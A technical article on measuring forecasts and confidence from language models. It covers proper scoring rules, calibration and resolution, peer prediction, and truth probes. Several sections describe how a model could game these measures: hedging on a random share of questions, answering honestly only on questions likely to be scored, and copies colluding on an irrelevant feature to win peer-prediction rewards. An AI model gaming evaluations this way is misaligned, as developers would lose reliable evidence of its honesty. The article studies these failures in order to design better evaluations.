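If one forecaster is more refined than another, it gets a better score under every strictly proper scoring rule. But in many pairs of forecasters, neither is more refined than the other. Suppose 30 of 100 statements are true. Forecaster A gives 12 of the true statements a probability of 1 and the remaining 88 statements a probability of 18/88. Forecaster B gives 40 of the false statements a probability of 0 and the remaining 60 statements a probability of 0.5. Both are perfectly calibrated, but neither set of forecasts can be produced from the other. The two can be compared by Brier score and by logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Lower is better for both. A has the better Brier score (0.143 against 0.150), but B has the better logarithmic score (0.416 against 0.446).

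This ambiguity doesn't arise when a calibrated forecaster hedges by replacing some of its answers with the base rate. Anyone could produce the hedged forecasts from the originals, so the hedged forecasts are less refined and score worse under every strictly proper scoring rule.

### Two kinds of hedging leave different traces

Suppose the informed forecaster moves all its forecasts halfway to 0.5, so that 0.8 becomes 0.65 and 0.086 becomes 0.293. The groups don't change, so resolution stays at 0.107. But reliability rises from 0 to 0.037, which worsens the Brier score from 0.103 to 0.140.

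Anyone who knows the outcomes can undo hedging toward 0.5 by moving the forecasts back toward 0 and 1. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a forecasting system built on language models whose raw forecasts clustered away from 0 and 1. Multiplying the log-odds of each forecast by √3, which pushes it away from 0.5, improved the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076 on a benchmark of 498 questions. Yuan and colleagues got slightly worse results when they stretched GPT-5.1's forecasts by about the same amount, so the right correction seems to depend on the system and the questions.

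Suppose instead that the informed forecaster gives its real opinion on a random half of the questions and answers 0.3 on the rest. Its forecasts are still perfectly calibrated, because 80% of the statements it rates at 0.8 are true and 30% of those it rates at 0.3 are true. But its resolution has halved to 0.054, and its Brier score is 0.156. DeGroot and Fienberg show that a random mixture of two calibrated forecasters is always calibrated. A forecaster can therefore hedge on any share of the questions, chosen at random, without changing its calibration.

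This second kind of hedging is also harder to repair. Zhu and Ebert point out that a statistical correction can fix reliability but can't improve resolution. Once a forecaster has given 0.3 for both a likely and an unlikely event, no formula applied to that number can separate them.

The same trick works for a model that states how confident it is in its own answers. If it gets 75% of them right and always says "75% confident", it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone find the errors. Confidence that only partly separates right answers from wrong ones is also of limited use. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25%, whose confidence in a right answer exceeds its confidence in a wrong one 71% of the time. A developer who withheld the least confident answers until the error rate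 fell to 5% would lose 52% of the correct ones.

A forecaster may not even need to know the base rate in advance. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2023) argue against using the calibration score to identify expertise, because a forecaster can always make that score arbitrarily small, and recommend the Brier score instead.

Coherence checks create another problem by adding negations to the set of questions. If every statement appears with its negation, exactly half of the statements are true. In the example, 30 of the 100 original statements and 70 of their negations are true, so the base rate for the 200 is 0.5. The even-odds forecaster is now perfectly calibrated, and its whole Brier score of 0.25 comes from the uncertainty term. A developer who measures calibration on such a set therefore can't detect even this simplest form of hedging.

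The base-rate forecaster answers 0.3 to the original questions and 0.7 to their negations, which gives it a resolution of 0.04 when the two sets are scored together. Those answers reflect only the fact that the original questions usually resolve "no", so it's safer to compute resolution on the originals alone.

### Sharpness subject to calibration

Calibration doesn't reward informative forecasts, so evaluating them requires a second criterion. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, proposed maximizing sharpness subject to calibration. They mostly considered forecasts of quantities such as wind speed, where a forecast is a probability distribution and a sharp forecast is a narrow one.

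One of their simulations shows why both parts are necessary. In each of 10,000 rounds, the computer draws a number μ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then draws the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. An ideal forecaster sees μ and reports the distribution that the outcome is drawn from. A "climatological" forecaster ignores μ and always reports the long-run distribution of outcomes, which has mean 0 and variance 2. Both forecasters' 50% intervals contained the outcome about 51% of the time, so checking coverage can't distinguish them. But the ideal forecaster's intervals had an average width of 1.35, compared with 1.91 for the climatological forecaster's.

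For yes-or-no questions, this works because resolution equals the variance of the forecasts after recalibration, as *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) shows. Recalibration doesn't change forecasts that are already calibrated, so their variance is their resolution. The informed forecaster's forecasts have a variance and a resolution of 0.107, while the random forecaster's have a variance of 0.16 but a resolution of zero.

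Gneiting and colleagues conjectured that maximizing sharpness subject to calibration is equivalent to ideal forecasting. Pohle (2020), in *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle*, notes that a later proof of this requires a strong form of calibration that real forecasts may not satisfy. Pohle instead proposes minimizing miscalibration and maximizing resolution together, which also makes sense for imperfect forecasters.

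A developer looking for hedging can compute sharpness today for a question about 2028, but can't measure resolution until the outcome is known. However, a forecaster can easily fake sharpness by making random forecasts extreme, as the random forecaster does, and can't fake resolution this way. A compromise is to establish calibration on questions with known outcomes and then treat sharpness as a sign of resolution on the others. This works only if the forecaster behaves the same way on both sets of questions, which a developer can't assume if only some questions affect the reward.

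Measuring resolution also requires many outcomes. If a forecaster gives each of 100 questions a different probability, every group contains one question, every observed frequency is 0 or 1, and the formula gives the maximum possible resolution of 0.21, even if the probabilities are random. Combining the forecasts into ten groups reduces the problem, but random probabilities would still show a resolution of about 0.02 by chance. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, calculate that detecting a Brier score 0.02 better than a betting market's takes about 350 resolved questions, and detecting an advantage of 0.01 takes about four times as many.

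### When low sharpness is correct

The main reason not to treat cautious forecasts as suspicious is that many events are hard to predict. For 100 tosses of a fair coin, the best possible forecaster answers 0.5 every time. These forecasts have no sharpness or resolution, but answering 0.9 or 0.1 instead would worsen the expected Brier score from 0.25 to 0.41.

When half of a set of statements are true, each one may be as unpredictable as a coin toss, or an expert may know which half are true. A forecaster that gives every statement a probability of 0.5 has the same record in both cases, so we can't tell from its record alone whether better forecasts were possible.

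In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) asked six Claude and Qwen models from 2024 and 2025 about events on the betting site Polymarket, without letting them search for news. For a Claude Opus model on recent questions, reliability was 0.012, resolution 0.034 and uncertainty 0.215, giving a Brier score of 0.193. Always quoting the base rate would have scored about 0.215. The model was fairly well calibrated but removed only about a sixth of the uncertainty.

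Li and colleagues also found that the models tended to make large errors on the same questions, and more so for events after their training data ended. The researchers suggest that the models share a strategy of hedging toward the base rate. That's possible, but models that lack the same news would also make the same errors, and a surprising outcome produces a large error for every reasonable forecaster.

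Comparison with a rival forecaster on the same questions helps here. *Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?* (2026) compares a statistical model of Italian football matches with the betting market. Their calibration errors were nearly equal, but the market's forecasts were sharper and scored better. The matches were therefore more predictable than the model's forecasts suggested, which could not be learned from the model's calibration. The market was even slightly underconfident about home wins.

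Pohle uses the same reasoning for economic forecasts. American professional forecasters' predictions of inflation and growth had little resolution one quarter ahead, but they clearly beat simple time-series models, which suggests that the problem is hard. The Bank of England's growth forecasts sometimes did worse than a simple benchmark, so they could have been improved. A better competing forecast proves that useful information existed, though not that the cautious forecaster had it. Failing to find a better forecast is weaker evidence that no such information existed, since all the forecasts compared may lack the same information.

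### Rare events

Distance from 0.5 becomes almost meaningless when nearly all the statements are false. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a conclave of 100 cardinals, with a separate question on whether each will become pope. One forecaster gives every cardinal 1%. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to each of the other 95.

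| | 1% for everyone | Five front-runners |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average distance from 0.5 | 0.490 | 0.490 |
| Reliability | 0 | 0.0005 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.0019 |
| Brier score | 0.0099 | 0.0085 |
| Sum of the 100 probabilities | 1 | 0.975 |

The first forecaster knows nothing about the candidates but looks extremely sharp, is perfectly calibrated, and is coherent. The second is more useful but slightly miscalibrated and, if one takes the rounded numbers literally, slightly incoherent. It does better only on resolution and Brier score, and its Brier advantage is so small that it would disappear in an average over ordinary questions.

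This suggests measuring sharpness as distance from the base rate instead of from 0.5. The Australian weather research group CAWCR uses the word this way, so a forecaster who always quotes the long-run frequency has no sharpness. But measuring it this way requires knowing the base rate, which means having outcomes for similar questions.

### Sharp on the easy questions only

A forecaster can also get a good overall score while hedging completely on the questions that matter. In the earlier example of 100 questions with 30 true statements, 60 of the questions might be easy. The forecaster gives a probability of 1 to the 10 easy statements that are true and 0 to the 50 that are false. On the 40 hard questions, where 20 statements are true, it always answers 0.5.

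This forecaster is perfectly calibrated. Its resolution of 0.11 and Brier score of 0.10 are both slightly better than the informed forecaster's, although it has contributed nothing on the hard questions. Computing resolution separately for the 40 hard questions reveals this, because the result is zero.

*Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar result for confidence in a model's answers. In a simulation with 100,000 questions and ten answers to each, one method based confidence only on the question's difficulty, so all ten answers to a question received the same confidence. The method was perfectly calibrated, its Brier score was 0.17, and a correct answer drawn from the whole set outranked an incorrect one 83% of the time. Yet it could not distinguish correct from incorrect answers to the same question.

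If nobody has labeled the questions as easy or hard, a stronger baseline can partly substitute for the labels. Siegert recommends replacing the constant base rate with the best forecast that is already easily available, such as one based on a trend. For forecasts of European summer temperatures, switching the baseline from the long-run distribution to a forecast based on the previous summer cut the measured resolution from 0.079 to 0.043 kelvin, so nearly half of the apparent information was already available from the previous summer's temperatures.

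## Proper scoring rules without known outcomes

When outcomes are available, a proper scoring rule makes a forecaster expect a worse score from hedging than from reporting its actual beliefs, so the developer doesn't have to detect hedging. Without outcomes, a score that depends only on the forecaster's own reports can't do this. The proposed solutions add outside information, either outcomes for some of the questions or other forecasters' reports.

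### The price of hedging when outcomes are known

Suppose a forecaster believes that a statement has probability p but reports x. The squared error will be (1 − x)² if the statement is true, which the forecaster expects with probability p, and x² if it is false. The expected Brier score is therefore

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = (x − p)² + p(1 − p)

The report doesn't affect the second term, and the first is zero only when x = p, so the honest report is the single best one. The first term is the penalty for hedging. A forecaster who believes 0.8 expects a score of 0.16 from reporting 0.8 and 0.25 from reporting 0.5, a penalty of 0.09. Small hedges add little to the expected score; reporting 0.75 adds only 0.0025.

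Not every reasonable-looking score has this property. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, use absolute error as an example. A forecaster who believes 0.6 expects an error of 0.48 from reporting 0.6 but 0.47 from reporting 0.65. Reporting 1 gives the lowest expected error, 0.40, so this score rewards exaggeration.

The logarithmic score is also proper. If a forecaster's belief is 0.8, honestly reporting 0.8 gives an expected score of 0.500, while reporting 0.5 gives 0.693. The logarithmic score differs from the Brier score mainly at the extremes. The Brier score for one forecast never exceeds 1, but a forecaster who gives probability 0 to something that happens gets an infinite logarithmic score.

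### Why no score can do this without outcomes

Suppose the questions are about 2028, and the developer has only the forecaster's reports. The developer can compute any score from them, such as a penalty for incoherence or a bonus for confident answers. The argument against any such score has four steps.

1. The score depends only on the reports, because the developer has nothing else to compute it from.
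2. Two forecasters who have different beliefs but make the same reports therefore get the same score.
3. So the reports that score best are the same for every forecaster, whatever they believe.
4. Any coherent set of forecasts could be somebody's honest belief. If honesty is to be a best policy for everyone, every coherent set has to get the same top score.

A fixed coherent report, such as the fair-coin forecasts described earlier, then scores as well as an honest one. The developer can break the tie by making some coherent reports score better than others, but those reports will score better whatever the forecaster believes. For example, if a bonus for confidence makes 1 and 0 the best answers to a claim and its negation, they are also the best answers for a forecaster who believes the claim has probability 0.5.

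A perfectly coherent forecaster that states its opinions ties with one that always answers 0.5. Real models are not perfectly coherent, so hedging usually scores better in practice. An honest model might answer 0.8 to a claim in one session and 0.25 to its negation in another, and the check penalizes it because the two answers don't sum to 1. A model that always answers 0.5 to such pairs avoids the penalty.

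The argument also applies to written reasoning, because the reasoning is another report and a model can learn to write whatever scores best. The developer therefore needs evidence that the model doesn't control.

### Dominance

Repairing incoherent forecasts can make them more accurate whatever happens, as the Mars example showed, but coherence still can't replace known outcomes. The table gives the sum of the two squared errors for four pairs of forecasts.

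| Forecasts for a claim and its negation | Cost if the claim is true | Cost if it is false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.10 | 1.30 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.08 | 1.28 |

Forecasts of 0.6 for an event and 0.6 for its negation are incoherent, and they score worse than 0.5 and 0.5 whether or not the event happens, so the second pair dominates the first. De Finetti showed in 1974 that every incoherent set of forecasts is dominated in this way under the Brier score. The philosopher James Joyce argued in 1998 that accuracy alone therefore gives people a reason to have coherent beliefs. Predd and colleagues extended the result to every continuous proper score. They also proved that if a set of forecasts is coherent, no other set scores at least as well in every case.

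The proof for the Brier score is geometric. Each pair of forecasts, one for a claim and one for its negation, is a point on a plane. The point (1, 0) represents the claim being true and (0, 1) represents it being false, and the coherent pairs lie on the line between them. The penalty for a forecast is its squared distance from the correct end of the line. A perpendicular from (0.6, 0.6) meets the line at (0.5, 0.5), which by Pythagoras's theorem is closer to both ends. Moving there reduces the penalty by 0.02, the square of the perpendicular's length. With more questions, the line becomes a solid shape with one corner for each possible world, and the point of the shape nearest to an incoherent forecast is closer to every corner than that forecast is. For other proper scores, Predd and colleagues replace squared distance with a generalized distance called a Bregman divergence.

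The nearest coherent pair to 0.6 and 0.6 is 0.5 and 0.5, a complete hedge, but only because the forecaster was equally confident in the claim and its negation. The nearest coherent pair to 0.9 and 0.3 is 0.8 and 0.2, which keeps the forecaster's view that the claim is probably true. Dominance doesn't justify replacing 0.9 and 0.3 with 0.5 and 0.5, because that would raise the loss from 0.10 to 0.50 if the claim is true. But a coherence penalty is zero for both replacements.

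Dominance also does not rank 0.5 and 0.5 against 0.8 and 0.2. The second pair receives a penalty of either 0.08 or 1.28, so its expected penalty is lower only for someone who thinks the claim is more than 65% likely. The converse proved by Predd and colleagues means that dominance never ranks one coherent forecast above another, so choosing between them requires either a belief about what is likely or a known outcome.

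### Scoring a random sample of questions

The most direct remedy is to obtain outcomes for some of the questions. Suppose the developer picks a tenth of them at random, without the forecaster knowing which, and applies the Brier score, where lower is better, only to those. Every expected score shrinks to a tenth. A forecaster who believes 0.8 now expects a score of 0.016 for answering honestly and 0.025 for answering 0.5. Honesty is still the single best policy, but its advantage over answering 0.5 has fallen from 0.09 to 0.009. The developer can multiply the scores by ten to restore that advantage, but this makes the training signal noisier.

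Another incentive to hedge can outweigh a small penalty for hedging. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, studied this problem with students who grade each other's essays and can save effort by grading carelessly. A teacher checks some of the grades, rewards students for matching the teacher's own grade, and gives a constant reward for the rest. The lowest checking rate that works is the value of the effort saved divided by the extra reward that careful grading earns when the teacher checks. If careful grading earns 0.5 more than the best lazy strategy and takes effort worth 0.05, the teacher has to check 10% of the grades. Above that rate, careful and honest grading is a student's best policy whatever the other students do. In a model's training, the competing incentive could be any other part of the loss that hedging reduces.

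The choice of which questions to score also has to be unpredictable. Nobody can score a forecast about 2028 until the outcome is known. If only questions that close soon affect the reward, a model can learn to answer those honestly and forecast 50% on the rest without losing reward. Developers can reduce this problem by training on past events and hiding everything published after a cutoff date, so that questions with known outcomes look like open ones. But the model may still recognize that a question about a distant year won't be scored.

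Coherence checks can help a little when a claim might be scored, because they require the forecast for its negation to be consistent with the honest forecast for the claim. The check for conjunctions is less strict because it accepts a range of forecasts. Forecasters can still hedge on unrelated questions about 2028.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

If no outcomes are available, a forecast can be scored against another forecaster's report instead. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed this in 2005 under the name peer prediction.

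*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) illustrates scoring without known outcomes with the example of a restaurant. The restaurant satisfies a fixed share of its customers, and people know beforehand only that this share is equally likely to be anything from 40% to 80%. A satisfied customer should therefore give another customer a 62% chance of being satisfied, and an unsatisfied customer should give 57%. The system asks each customer only whether they were satisfied, converts the answer into the corresponding forecast, and scores that forecast against another customer's answer using a version of the Brier score in which higher is better.

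| Customer's answer | Payment if the other says "satisfied" | Payment if the other says "unsatisfied" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfied | 0.715 | 0.226 |
| Unsatisfied | 0.624 | 0.358 |

If the other customers are honest, a customer does best by being honest too. A satisfied customer expects 0.530 from telling the truth and 0.524 from lying, while an unsatisfied one expects 0.509 and 0.503, respectively. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, meaning nobody can gain by changing strategy alone.

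But it is also an equilibrium for everyone to say "satisfied" regardless of the meal, and this gives everyone 0.715, compared with an average of about 0.52 for honesty. Gao and colleagues explain that such equilibria always exist because no forecaster has a reason to base their report on what they observed when nobody else does.

Both papers discuss an experiment on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk in which participants coordinated on uninformative answers. The participants told the truth more often when the experimenters paid them a flat fee. Kong and colleagues caution that the task took little effort and that nobody had told the participants about the honest equilibrium.

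A paraphrase check is a similar game between two sessions of the same model. Each session's answer scores well if it matches the other's, so a model that always answers 0.5 always scores well.

### Making empty reports pay less

Researchers haven't been able to eliminate these empty equilibria, but they have found several ways to make them less rewarding.

Kong and colleagues fine a participant whenever all the *other* participants give the same answer. The fine penalizes unanimity without changing which strategies are equilibria, because a participant's own answer doesn't affect it. The group has to be large enough that honest people rarely agree unanimously. In a harder version of the restaurant example, where the share of satisfied customers is between 50% and 90%, a group of 30 is enough, but the method can't work with two people. Setting the payments also requires knowing the prior probabilities.

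Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed another approach in 2013, which uses many similar questions. It pays two forecasters based on how often they agree on the same question, minus how often their answers to different questions match. Suppose half of a set of statements are true, and two forecasters each judge 80% of them correctly, with independent errors. They agree on 68% of statements, and their answers to different statements match half the time, so they earn 0.18. If both always say "yes", they agree on everything, but their answers to different statements also always match, so they earn nothing. If instead one of them says "yes" to a random half of the statements without considering them, the payment falls to 0.09.

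*An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) generalizes this by paying for the mutual information between two forecasters' reports, which measures how much one report reveals about the other. Reports that ignore the evidence reveal nothing about each other and earn zero. Changing a report without new evidence can't make it reveal more about the other, so with enough questions, no strategy earns more than honesty, whatever the others do.

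However, relabelling the answers doesn't reduce the information. If both forecasters swap "yes" and "no", they earn as much as before. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that no truthful design can reward honesty strictly more than relabelling unless the designer knows the prior. Moving every forecast halfway to 0.5 is also a relabelling, since 0.8 always becomes 0.65 and 0.2 always becomes 0.35. A payment for mutual information therefore discourages a forecaster from giving the same answer to likely and unlikely events, but not from moving all its forecasts towards 0.5 by a fixed formula.

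Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, introduced in 2004, works with a single question. Respondents give their own answer and predict how others will answer, and an answer scores higher if it is more common than people predicted. If 70% say "yes" and the typical prediction was 60%, a "yes" scores ln(0.7/0.6), or about 0.15, and a "no" scores ln(0.3/0.4), or about −0.29. If everyone gives the same empty answer and predicts that everyone will, the answer is exactly as common as predicted and scores zero. Prelec's guarantee that the honest equilibrium scores at least as well as any other requires infinitely many respondents, though later designs work with fewer.

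Prediction markets can use the same principle. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) describes a market that pays forecasters for improving on the previous forecast, using a later forecast in place of the outcome to measure the improvement. If everyone repeats an uninformative forecast, everyone after the first forecaster earns nothing.

### Agreement about the wrong thing

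These designs work against forecasters who ignore the question completely, but much less well against those who all respond to the same irrelevant feature of it. Students can grade essays by length, for example, which is quick and produces close agreement. Gao and colleagues prove that no design based only on reports can guarantee that honesty is the best strategy in such cases, unless the designer knows how the useful information is distributed. If careful grading also takes effort, every such design has settings in which honesty leaves everyone worse off than the shortcut does.

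Copies of a language model can do this especially easily. Suppose two copies answer "yes" whenever the event's name has an even number of letters, like the random forecaster described earlier, and half the names do. They agree on every statement, and their answers to different statements match half the time, so they earn 0.50 under Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment, compared with 0.18 for the honest forecasters, who were right 80% of the time.

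Occasionally checking reports against the truth removes this advantage, but peer prediction may then no longer be useful. Gao and colleagues compared two ways of rewarding the reports that the teacher doesn't check, peer prediction and a flat payment. Under fairly natural conditions, every peer prediction design they examined needed at least as many checks as the flat payment. With a flat payment, the checks only have to give each student individually a reason to report truthfully. Because peer prediction rewards students for doing what everyone else does, the checks also have to outweigh that reward.

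### Peer prediction with language models

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses peer prediction to train and evaluate language models. A small model, called the expert, estimates how likely one participant's answer is, first without help and then after reading a second participant's answer. The second participant's score is the increase in log probability. An empty answer doesn't help the expert predict the other answer, so it scores about zero. Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models share the same prior beliefs, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives a higher score. If the priors differ, an approximate version of this result holds for a large and varied enough group.

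In the main peer prediction experiment, researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B to give deceptive answers, then trained it again to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. The second round of training recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert model used in scoring had only 135 million parameters.

The results depended heavily on the choice of expert. In a separate test, scores correlated with correctness at 0.19 when the expert had 0.5 billion parameters but at −0.16 when it had 7 billion, so wrong answers tended to score slightly higher with the larger expert. With a 7-billion-parameter expert and four participants, deceptive answers scored better than honest ones once at least two participants were deceptive. With a much smaller expert, honest answers mostly still scored better. Qiu and colleagues leave collusion as an open problem. They tested deception rather than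 hedging, so the evidence that such training discourages hedged answers is still mainly theoretical.

### Five proper scores, five different forecasters

Even when every question has a known outcome, the choice of proper score affects what a model learns. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B five times, changing only the reward. Each run used the same 7,076 questions about past news events and hid all information published after each question's cutoff date. The rewards were the Brier, logarithmic and spherical scores and two beta scores, which can give extra weight to errors in a chosen part of the probability scale. Beta(2,8) emphasizes low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) emphasizes those near 0.5.

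The table shows the results on 965 new questions. Calibration error is the average gap between forecasts and observed frequencies across ten groups of forecasts. Discrimination is the chance that an event that happened got a higher forecast than one that didn't.

| Training reward | Brier score | Calibration error | Discrimination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
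| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

All five rewards improved the Brier score. The trained models also used low probabilities much more often than the original model, which suits a set of questions where only 28.5% of the events happened.

The models trained on the Brier and logarithmic scores were about equally accurate, but for different reasons. According to a statistical model, more of the Brier-trained model's improvement came from information about the outcomes, while more of the log-trained model's came from less random variation in its forecasts. When Turtel and colleagues repeated both conditions with three random seeds, this contrast remained, but the gap in discrimination disappeared, with both averaging 0.740. The log-trained models were still better calibrated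 on average, with a calibration error of 0.043 against 0.066. The other three rewards had only one run each, so small differences between them may be due to chance.

These differences are consistent with the proof that honesty is best under every proper score, because the proof identifies the best report but not how much worse the others are. During training, the model made eight forecasts for each question, and the algorithm reinforced those that scored better than the group's average. The strength of the reinforcement depended on the differences between their scores. If an event happens, forecasts of 0.05 and 0.15 differ by 1.10 on the logarithmic score, over five times the difference between 0.45 and 0.55. On the Brier score, the first difference is less than twice the second. With a limited number of training steps, the two scores can therefore produce different forecasters.

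The choice of scoring rule also affects how heavily hedging is penalized. Under the Brier score, a model that estimates a probability of 0.02 but reports 0.10 receives a penalty of 0.0064, a fourteenth of the penalty for reporting 0.5 instead of 0.8. Under the logarithmic score, the smaller hedge receives more than a quarter of the larger hedge's penalty. Beta(8,8) gives errors at probabilities near 0.1 less than a thousandth of the weight it gives errors near 0.5, so it barely penalizes hedging on rare events. That may be why the model trained on it remained poorly calibrated on questions where most events didn't happen.

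The training algorithm can also distort a proper score. A common version divides each reward by the spread of rewards within its group, and many developers add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Turtel and colleagues left out both because either one would have changed the incentive the scoring rule was meant to provide.

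## Weighing coherence against confidence in a training objective

A score that doesn't use outcomes can't make honesty the best strategy for every forecaster, but a developer can still discourage hedging. This is usually done by adding a confidence term to the training loss, which penalizes uncommitted answers without using outcomes. The term's weight is hard to choose, because the model still gains by hedging if the weight is too small and gains by exaggerating if it is too large.

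### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known loss of this kind in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They wanted to extract knowledge already present in a language model's activations (the numbers a network computes while it processes a text) without training the model or using any correct answers.

Contrast-consistent search turns each yes-or-no question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The model reads both, and a small classifier called a probe converts the activations for each statement into a probability that the statement is true. The researchers first subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" statements from those of each "Yes" statement, and do the same for "No", to stop the probe from just detecting the last word.

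Write p⁺ for the probability that the probe gives to the "Yes" statement and p⁻ for the probability it gives to the "No" statement. The loss for each question is

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first part, the consistency loss, is the squared negation gap. A probe can bring it to zero by answering 0.5 to everything, so Burns and colleagues added the second part, the confidence loss, which is small only if at least one of the two probabilities is close to 0. The confidence loss would not work alone either, because a probe could minimize it by answering 0 to both statements.

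If the two probabilities already add up to 1, only the confidence loss remains, and it equals the square of the smaller probability.

| Probability of "Yes" | Probability of "No" | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Hedging now scores worst among coherent answers. But since cats are mammals, the last row is a confident error, and it scores as well as the confident correct answer above it. The loss also penalizes justified uncertainty. For a fair coin toss, the honest answer has a loss of 0.25, while a confident guess has a loss of zero.

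The loss is the same for both confident answers, so it can't show whether a high probe output means "true" or "false". Burns and colleagues computed the accuracy both ways and took the higher figure. They note that conjunctions could in principle distinguish the two readings. A reversed probe gives 0 to a true statement, 1 to a false one, and 1 to their conjunction, which is false. A conjunction can't be more probable than either of its parts, so the reversed probe fails this check.

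Across five models and ten datasets, the probe was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, after correcting for their bias toward one of the answers, and a probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%. To test misleading prompts, Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before the real ones. The direct accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy did not fall.

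The loss may not have contributed much to this. Burns and colleagues also tried a method that uses neither consistency nor confidence. It takes the differences between the activations for "Yes" and "No", finds the direction in which they vary most, and splits the questions along it. That method was right 70.1% of the time, only about one point less than the method trained with the loss.

### What else satisfies the loss

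Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can reach a loss of zero with any yes-or-no rule. For example, the rule could be to answer "yes" when a question has an even number of letters. The probe then gives a probability of 1 to the "Yes" statement and 0 to the "No" statement for those questions, and does the reverse for all others. The probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0, so both parts of the loss are zero. This probe is confident, unlike the fair-coin forecaster, but it is just as coherent and its answers are just as uninformative about what is true.

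Their other theorem covers probes that are neither perfectly coherent nor perfectly confident. It uses a corrected confidence loss, because the original rewards only answers near 0 and so has a downward bias. (Under the original loss, a probe that has to give every statement the same number does best with 0.4, not 0.5.) The corrected version takes the more extreme of the two answers and squares its distance from the nearer end of the scale. Suppose a probe gives 0.9 and 0.3 to a pair of statements. Subtracting each number from 1 gives 0.1 and 0.7, which reverses the verdict. In both cases the sum is 0.2 away from 1 and the more extreme answer is 0.1 from an end of the scale, so the loss is 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.05. One can therefore reverse the verdict on any set of questions without changing the loss.

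These theorems show that useless probes with a perfect score exist, but not that training finds them or that a probe as simple as a weighted sum can express them. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model, and two smaller models. The probe originally did well at telling positive movie reviews from negative ones. They then added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%), and in many of the 50 training runs the probe separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

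A more realistic version added a randomly chosen opinion from a character named Alice to each review. The probe learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of the content of the review. In a subtler version, the prompt stated that Alice dislikes capitalism and gives wrong answers whenever a text is about a company. Almost half of the probes then matched Alice's wrong answers about companies but stayed accurate on other topics. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting values.

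The effect was weaker in a model trained to follow instructions, where Alice had to repeat her opinion several times before the probes followed it reliably. Farquhar and colleagues also caution that the probe may not represent Alice's beliefs at all, and might only detect whether the opinion in the prompt matches the answer at the end.

More checks would rule out some of these features, such as the letter-counting rule, which gives unrelated answers to a question and its paraphrase. But Farquhar and colleagues expect the problem to persist, because language models are good at simulating what other people believe, and another person's beliefs can satisfy every check that the truth satisfies. A confidence term forces the system to take sides, but some other part of the system determines which side, and in these experiments it was whichever feature stood out most in the activations. The result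 can be worse than hedging, because a reader can at least see that an answer of 0.5 is uncommitted.

### Labels that predict each other

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, responded to this problem by redefining coherence. Their algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization, labels a set of statements as true or false and then trains the model on its own labels. It searches for labels that the pretrained model can predict from each other. The model assigns a probability to each statement's label, given all the other statements and their labels. The sum of the logarithms of these probabilities is the set's mutual predictability.

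Because every label is "True" or "False", the model can't answer 0.5. It can still give every statement the same label, which is uninformative and very easy to predict. Suppose there are 100 statements, in 50 pairs of the form "Chatbot response A is better than B" and "Chatbot response B is better than A". If the model predicts each correct label with probability 0.8, the correct labels score 100 × ln 0.8, or −22.3. If the labels are all "True" and the model therefore predicts each one with probability 0.99, they score 100 × ln 0.99, or −1.0.

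To block this, Wen and colleagues subtract the number of logical contradictions from the score. Judging A better than B and B better than A counts as a contradiction, as does accepting two different answers to the same mathematical or factual question.

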